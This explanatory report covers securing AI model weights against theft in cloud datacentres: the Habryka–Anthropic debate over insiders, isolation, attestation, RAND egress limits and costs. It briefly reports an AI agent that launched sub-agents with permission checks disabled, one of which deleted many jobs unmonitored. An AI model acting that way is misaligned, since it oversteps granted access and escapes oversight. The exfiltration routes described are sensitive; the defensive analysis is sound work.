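Habryka guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic replied that the theft would be a crime and that Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely, but pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a comparable risk taken by a large company. He complained that Anthropic was not following the policy, though he did not think its use of these clouds was especially reckless.

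Anthropic's Jason Clinton, one of the security officers who helped with the SL5 draft, responded that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud and has made no exceptions. He later said that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover this threat. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at other companies who have authorised access. He also said he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups when models are at this level of capability, and doubted that cloud executives would approve such a theft.

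Habryka objected that this definition of a sophisticated insider might include 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with permission to access the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process them. He did not think thousands of people at the cloud companies had this permission. Neither he nor Clinton said how many did, and Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

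The definition determines what Anthropic has promised:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does the promise cover theft by a cloud provider's staff? |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the systems that process the weights | No, if they have that access |
| Anyone with permission to access the weights themselves | Yes, unless they have that permission |

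Habryka favoured the first reading and Karnofsky the third. Both readings require Anthropic to be well protected against a datacentre technician without permission to access the weights. Karnofsky believed it was, although he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected.

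Another commenter defended the providers, citing AWS. AWS says that its Nitro system gives employees no way to access customers' data, and the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The commenter argued that being able to walk into a server room does not give someone access to the data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what datacentres would need to do to resist physical attacks, and took it to mean that current ones fall short.

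Both points have merit, but they concern different attackers. Nitro's limits should stop a lone administrator, but they are much weaker against AWS as a company, because AWS controls the buildings and writes the firmware. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop support Habryka's view of hardware access, although none of their published tests copied weights from a GPU. If a provider's leadership decided to steal the weights, a developer would have to rely largely on the law, its contracts and the provider's fear of getting caught.

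Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud providers, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer next version. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made smaller changes up to May, but no entry in its published version history mentions cloud providers' staff (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 remains relevant because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to at least that level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The February risk report again covers corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders, but its definition of them still doesn't specify whether they must work for Anthropic.

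### Routes that need no neighbour

The simplest way to steal weights without attacking the cloud is through someone at the developer who already has access to them. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for such access, but says its security is not enough to stop sophisticated insiders. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop either these insiders or states with new chains of zero-day attacks.

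The promise to stop criminals may also be weaker because it excludes insiders. A commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that organised criminals often break into an employee's account and use that employee's access. If many technical staff can reach the systems that process weights, a criminal has many accounts to target.

Software that acts for an employee can misuse access too. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because nothing was monitoring it. The agent took no weights, but it was running with the developer's permission, so reserving the whole cluster for the developer would not have kept it out.

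Stolen credentials give an outsider similar access. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from a tip that contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic ended the access on the day it learned of it and says that nobody took weights or customer data. The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, so revoking it was enough to shut them out. Credentials for the weight storage would have been far more dangerous, because a thief could keep any weights they had downloaded.

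A supplier's mistakes can also expose a developer. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that security researchers link the hacking group Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from RSA, whose SecurID tokens generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The thieves took secret keys used to generate those codes. Even RSA customers that kept their most sensitive systems on dedicated machines would have had to worry about who could log in.

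## Which isolation measures are practical, and what do they cost?

A developer that runs large models can keep other tenants away from its weights without renting many extra GPUs, because its models already fill whole machines. Separate keys, tighter permissions and checks on each new machine mostly take staff time. Later measures are far more burdensome. A secure building can take years to prepare, and a strict limit on outgoing data can make a public service impossible. Under RAND's example limit, the 1 TB model could send only about 400 tokens per second to all its users combined.

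The measures below protect that model in rough order of effort.

### Machines and keys

The developer should start by renting only whole machines, so that no outsider shares a GPU or a host with the model. This stops side channels between tenants, Rowhammer attacks by other tenants and escapes from their virtual machines. Only the provider can enforce this separation, and a developer working inside a virtual machine cannot reliably see who else is on the host. The developer can compare the machine's size with the provider's documentation, but a written guarantee is better evidence. The guarantee should also cover any replacement machines the provider supplies after a failure.

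A customer that shares a host needs more detailed evidence. Red Hat advises operators to label every GPU with the group of GPUs it can communicate with, and to monitor whether each workload receives GPUs from the expected group. Allocation mistakes often show up as unexplained slowdowns. The customer could ask the provider for these records.

Next, the developer should keep its encryption keys on devices that don't also run less sensitive work. This prevents a neighbour from slowly extracting a key through a side channel and then downloading the weights. It costs little, because key servers need no GPUs and a few of them can serve hundreds of model machines. Some providers also rent hardware security modules to single customers. The developer can test the arrangement by requesting a key from an unapproved machine. The request should fail and appear in the logs.

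The systems that administer the machines also need to be isolated. NVIDIA says that tenants must not share a Kubernetes control plane, the software that assigns work within a cluster and stores its secrets, such as passwords. But it accepts running different tenants' control planes in virtual machines on the same physical servers, which uses the hardware more efficiently. A developer could therefore have every GPU host to itself while its cluster's secrets are stored on a server shared with other tenants. To avoid this, the developer has to ask explicitly for dedicated control-plane servers.

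A developer can also make a stolen login less useful. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections that employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. These controls require no extra hardware in the datacentre and protect against some attacks that dedicated machines cannot stop.

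### Network and storage

The model also needs its own network partition and storage account. The partition should allow only the connections the model uses, and the storage service should release weight files only to the machines that run the model. This avoids the kind of open internal file store that Wiz researchers found at SAP.

The developer sets the permissions, and the provider configures the switches and network cards. The developer can test the permissions by trying to reach the weights from machines and accounts that should not have access. It usually cannot inspect the provider's equipment, so it needs either an independent test report or permission to run its own tests from a second account.

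Having fewer copies of the weights makes isolation easier. RAND recommends storing weights in a small number of centrally managed places and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy. It also suggests planting a fake copy that no employee has a reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm, though many experts believe such traps are ineffective.

### Checks when a machine changes hands

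Between tenants, the provider should wipe each machine and check its firmware. NVIDIA describes three parts to the firmware check:

1. **Secure boot.** As the machine starts, each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. Unsigned code does not load.
2. **Measured boot.** The machine also computes a fingerprint of each piece it loads and records it in a security chip called a TPM. This leaves evidence even if an attacker has stolen a signing key.
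3. **Remote attestation.** The provider's checking service sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns the number with the recorded fingerprints, which shows that the answer is not an old one. The service then compares the fingerprints with approved values.

NVIDIA wants operators to run this check on every processor that runs an operating system, including those in management controllers and network cards. Checking only the main processors could miss an implant in either. A customer can ask for the results for each machine it receives, and may be able to run the check itself on bare metal.

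Cleaning a machine between customers adds proportionally more to the cost of short rentals. A two-hour handover adds about 8 percent to the cost of a one-day rental but only 0.02 percent to the cost of a one-year rental. NVIDIA lists this cleaning among the reasons bare metal costs more than virtual machines.

A developer that buys its own machines has to check new equipment too. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read a chip's protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical parts, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests.

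### Less software near the weights

The developer can then limit machines that hold weights to a small set of reviewed and signed programs. This gives an intruder fewer flaws to exploit and blocks altered programs, such as those an attacker could have planted in Hugging Face's image registry.

For a public service, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens or the scores the model gives to possible tokens. Researchers need more than this, so RAND proposes two functions for them. One runs data forward through the model and returns the output of the final layer. The other works backwards from the final layer to calculate the adjustments used in training. Neither returns the weights. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. For example, if a function returns even a single weight, a thief can copy the whole model by calling it for every weight in turn.

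The main drawback of this measure is that it takes up researchers' time. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work don't meet the measure's conditions, because they give full access to the weights. A developer would have to adapt these tools or confine them to an isolated network.

RAND recommends keeping a read-only master copy of the software and frequently comparing the running programs with it to check that nobody has changed them. Customers of the model service cannot make this comparison, so they have to rely on attestation or an outside auditor.

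### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave, but not how fast it can enter. It is meant to keep even an intruder who controls the model's machines from copying the weights out quickly. At SL3, RAND offers a limit as one option for researchers who run their own code beside the weights. At SL4, it asks for a limit on all continuous connections out of the protected area. Hardware has to enforce this limit, for example through low-capacity cables, because an intruder might be able to turn off a software limit.

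RAND's example output limit for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, though RAND says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. For the 1 TB model, this is 50 GB per year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At four bytes per token, the model can send out about 400 tokens per second.

The table shows how long a thief using the whole allowance would need to copy different data, assuming the model stores each weight in 16 bits.

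| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 50 GB per year |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 20 years |
| The same weights, reduced to 4 bits each | 250 GB | 5 years |
| A quarter of the reduced weights | 62.5 GB | 15 months |
| One customer's adapter | 2 GB | 15 days |
| One prompt | 10 KB | 6 seconds |

The reduced copies matter because models can still perform well with 4-bit weights. RAND adds that a quarter of a model might provide dangerous capabilities, since many models consist partly of specialised sections called experts. It therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. That would limit the 1 TB model to 40 tokens per second, about the speed of a single conversation.

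Limits based on a model's size are also impractical for small models. A yearly limit of five percent of a 16 GB model's size would allow about six tokens per second. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

The limits on individual accounts have to fit within a total limit. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together they could send out 600 GB in a year, or 60 percent of the 1 TB model. A thief who controlled all of them could copy the 4-bit version in five months.

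The weight files also have to be behind the speed limit on outgoing data, or a thief with a valid storage password could bypass the limit and download them. On rented machines, the provider would have to install the hardware that enforces the limit. The developer can then test it by trying to send out a large file and measuring the speed.

### What a limit allows

For internal research, 400 tokens per second comes to about 34 million tokens per day, or 68,000 for each of 500 researchers. People reading answers could manage with that, but AI agents that work all day might not. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save capacity:

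- Put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.
- Combine or summarise experimental results before they leave.
- Have the protected model send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside can carry out.

If nine-tenths of a model's tokens are intermediate reasoning, removing them would stretch the allowance tenfold.

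A public service needs far more capacity. One machine with eight H200s, handling 100 requests at once, would produce about 3,800 tokens per second, nearly ten times the limit for the whole deployment. A service with 1,000 such machines would send out about 15 MB per second, enough to carry 1 TB in 18 hours.

A public developer could instead limit each machine to the amount of text it normally sends. A thief who controlled one machine would need about six months to copy the 4-bit version of the model, but with 100 machines they could copy a different part from each and finish in about two days. The limit would give the developer more time to detect a theft, but it could not prevent one by itself.

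Anthropic's May 2025 report said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its model weights. It called the controls experimental, and the report does not give the rate. Anthropic said the work had forced it to understand how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to threats. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. This aim is weaker than RAND's because it still depends on someone noticing the attempt.

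Anthropic also described the limits as a step towards airgapped networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had not focused on physical security to match, but planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap gives no new figures for egress limits.

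The same update describes a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of model weights. Such a check could support an egress limit, because if an intruder replaced the model's answers with disguised pieces of its weights, the output should no longer match what the model would have produced.

### A separate cage, room or site

Physical separation protects against people and equipment near the machines. A cage keeps other customers' technicians away from the servers, but it doesn't necessarily block the electronic signals that RAND is concerned about at SL4. A room with solid walls and no untrusted equipment protects better, and a separate site also keeps other organisations' staff out of the building.

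At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the machines. It also calls for frequent searches for intruders, such as every hour, and more thorough searches for unauthorised devices at regular intervals, such as every month. At SL4, it bans phones, laptops and other digital devices from the area.

Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 requirements on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. Their draft calls for entrances that stop one person from following another inside, shielding against radio signals, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. A developer has to plan for these features years ahead.

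In a rented building, the landlord has to agree to the construction work and to limits on its own staff. The developer can inspect the site, compare the entry logs with its list of approved visitors, and hire specialists to try to break in.

### What providers sell

Providers offer several products that could deliver some of these measures. The names vary, so the table describes what each usually means.

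| Product | What the customer gets | Who runs the machines | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated instance | A virtual machine on a server with no other customer's virtual machines; it may restart on a different server | The provider | Whether it is available for the required GPU |
| Dedicated host | A specific server, on which the customer places its own virtual machines | The provider | Whether it is available for the required GPU |
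| Bare metal | A physical machine without the provider's hypervisor | The customer, although the provider usually keeps remote management | Firmware checks and control of the management controller |
| Reserved cluster | A guaranteed amount of computing capacity for a set period | Usually the provider | Whether the machines stay the same and whether other customers share the switches |
| Colocation | Space, power and cooling for machines the customer owns | The customer | Who can enter the area and how the site records visits |
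| Own datacentre | The building and its equipment | The developer and its contractors | The developer's own staff, contractors and suppliers |

Reserving a cluster guarantees that enough machines will be available, but it may not guarantee that no other customer shares them. This often makes little difference for large GPU machines, because one customer's virtual machine fills the host. AWS and Google do not let customers reserve whole hosts for many of their newest GPUs, so a developer may have to rely on the machine's size and a contract to keep other customers off the host.

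Bare metal gives tenants more access to the firmware, so it suits a developer that keeps machines for years and can check them thoroughly. It is less suitable when machines change hands every day.

Colocation and ownership give a developer control over who administers its machines. They would also remove much of Habryka's concern that a cloud company's executives could order a theft, although a colocation landlord still controls the building. But the developer then has to do the security work that a cloud provider would otherwise do. Anthropic added goals for datacentre security in October 2026, as it expanded its own datacentres and its use of bare metal.

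A developer can also require stronger security from its partners without changing products. According to its May 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. The requirements include "logical separation", which software can provide, but do not mention dedicated machines.

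### When good virtualisation may be enough

AWS's Nitro system is the best evidence that a shared host can be safe enough for some customers. Older hypervisors often handled storage and networking for every virtual machine. Nitro does this work on separate cards, so its hypervisor mainly divides the processors and memory. A hypervisor that does less gives attackers fewer places to look for flaws.

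AWS itself makes the claims about reserved processor cores and restricted operators, and customers cannot easily confirm them. NCC Group's review is useful independent evidence about the limits on AWS's employees, but it cannot show that every server follows the design or that the software contains no errors.

L1TF Reloaded was a more practical test, and it obtained no customer data from AWS. This supports the design, although the test covered only one type of attack on older Intel processors.

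A small firm can reasonably accept this level of protection, especially if the provider gives its virtual machine a whole GPU. A developer that expects attackers with zero-days has less reason to accept it, because one unknown flaw in the hypervisor could defeat it. The 1 TB model already fills its hosts, which leaves little or no room for other customers' virtual machines.

### What idle machines cost

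The main cost of dedicated hardware is paying for it while it is idle. The cost of a useful GPU-hour is the hourly price divided by the share of time the GPU is busy. Suppose a GPU costs $4 per hour and is busy 70 percent of the time in a shared pool but 50 percent in a dedicated one. A useful hour then costs $5.71 in the shared pool and $8 in the dedicated one, or 1.4 times as much. At these rates of use, the ratio is the same whatever the hourly price.

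Customers who rent by the hour pay for the pool's idle time indirectly, because the provider includes it in the price. A long reservation has a lower hourly rate but is charged whether or not the GPU is in use. If a GPU costs $4 an hour on demand and $2.40 an hour reserved, the reservation is cheaper for anyone who uses the GPU more than 60 percent of the time, and dedicated hardware could save them money.

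Renting whole hosts raises costs most for small customers. A firm whose 16 GB model needs one GPU would pay about $35,000 per year at $4 per hour. Renting an eight-GPU host to avoid sharing it with other customers would cost about $280,000, with seven GPUs idle. A developer that needs 100 GPUs would have to rent 104 to fill whole hosts, which would cost 4 percent more. The 1 TB model uses all eight GPUs on each H200 machine, so it leaves none idle.

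Large services also need proportionally less spare capacity to handle changes in demand. If requests arrive independently, the typical variation in their number grows only with the square root of the average. A service that handles 10 requests at once on average would need room for about 20 to cover variations three times the typical size, so it would use about half its capacity. A service that averages 10,000 would need room for 10,300 and use 97 percent. Real services need more spare capacity than this because many customers are active at the same time of day.

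A large developer can fill quiet periods with training or research, but RAND's rule against running less-secure applications on machines that hold weights would limit this to equally protected work.

Backup machines also cost small firms proportionally more. A firm with one dedicated host needs a second to keep its service running after a failure, which doubles the cost. A developer with 100 hosts might keep three spare, adding 3 percent.

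Dedicated machines also avoid some software conflicts between tenants. Red Hat describes two tenants that need different versions of a GPU driver. Because they share the host's kernel, both have to use the same version, which is wrong for one of them. Separate virtual machines can also solve this problem, and they cost less than separate hosts.

### Three sets of measures

The table applies these measures to a small firm that has fine-tuned a 16 GB model, a developer that serves the 1 TB model to the public, and a laboratory that keeps a 1 TB model for internal use.

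| Measure | Small firm | Public developer | Laboratory with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A whole GPU in its own virtual machine, with confidential computing if available | Whole hosts with a written guarantee | Whole hosts that it owns or keeps for years |
| Keys | A managed key service, with keys that expire quickly | Dedicated key and control-plane servers | Dedicated devices inside the protected area |
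| Network and storage | A private storage account with few permitted users | A separate partition, and few copies of the weights | No connection to outside networks |
| Handover | Encrypted local files, and a written promise to wipe drives | Firmware results for every new machine | Its own tests and inspection of new equipment |
| Software | Prompt updates and no untrusted model files | A small set of signed programs | Only tested and signed programs, with no direct access to the weights |
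| Outgoing data | Alerts for unusual transfers | A limit on each machine, with monitoring | A hardware limit on the whole protected area |
| Building | An ordinary cloud datacentre | A cage or separate room at the most important sites | A separate room or site |
| Main cost | Staff time | Spare machines and security staff | Slower research and years of preparation |
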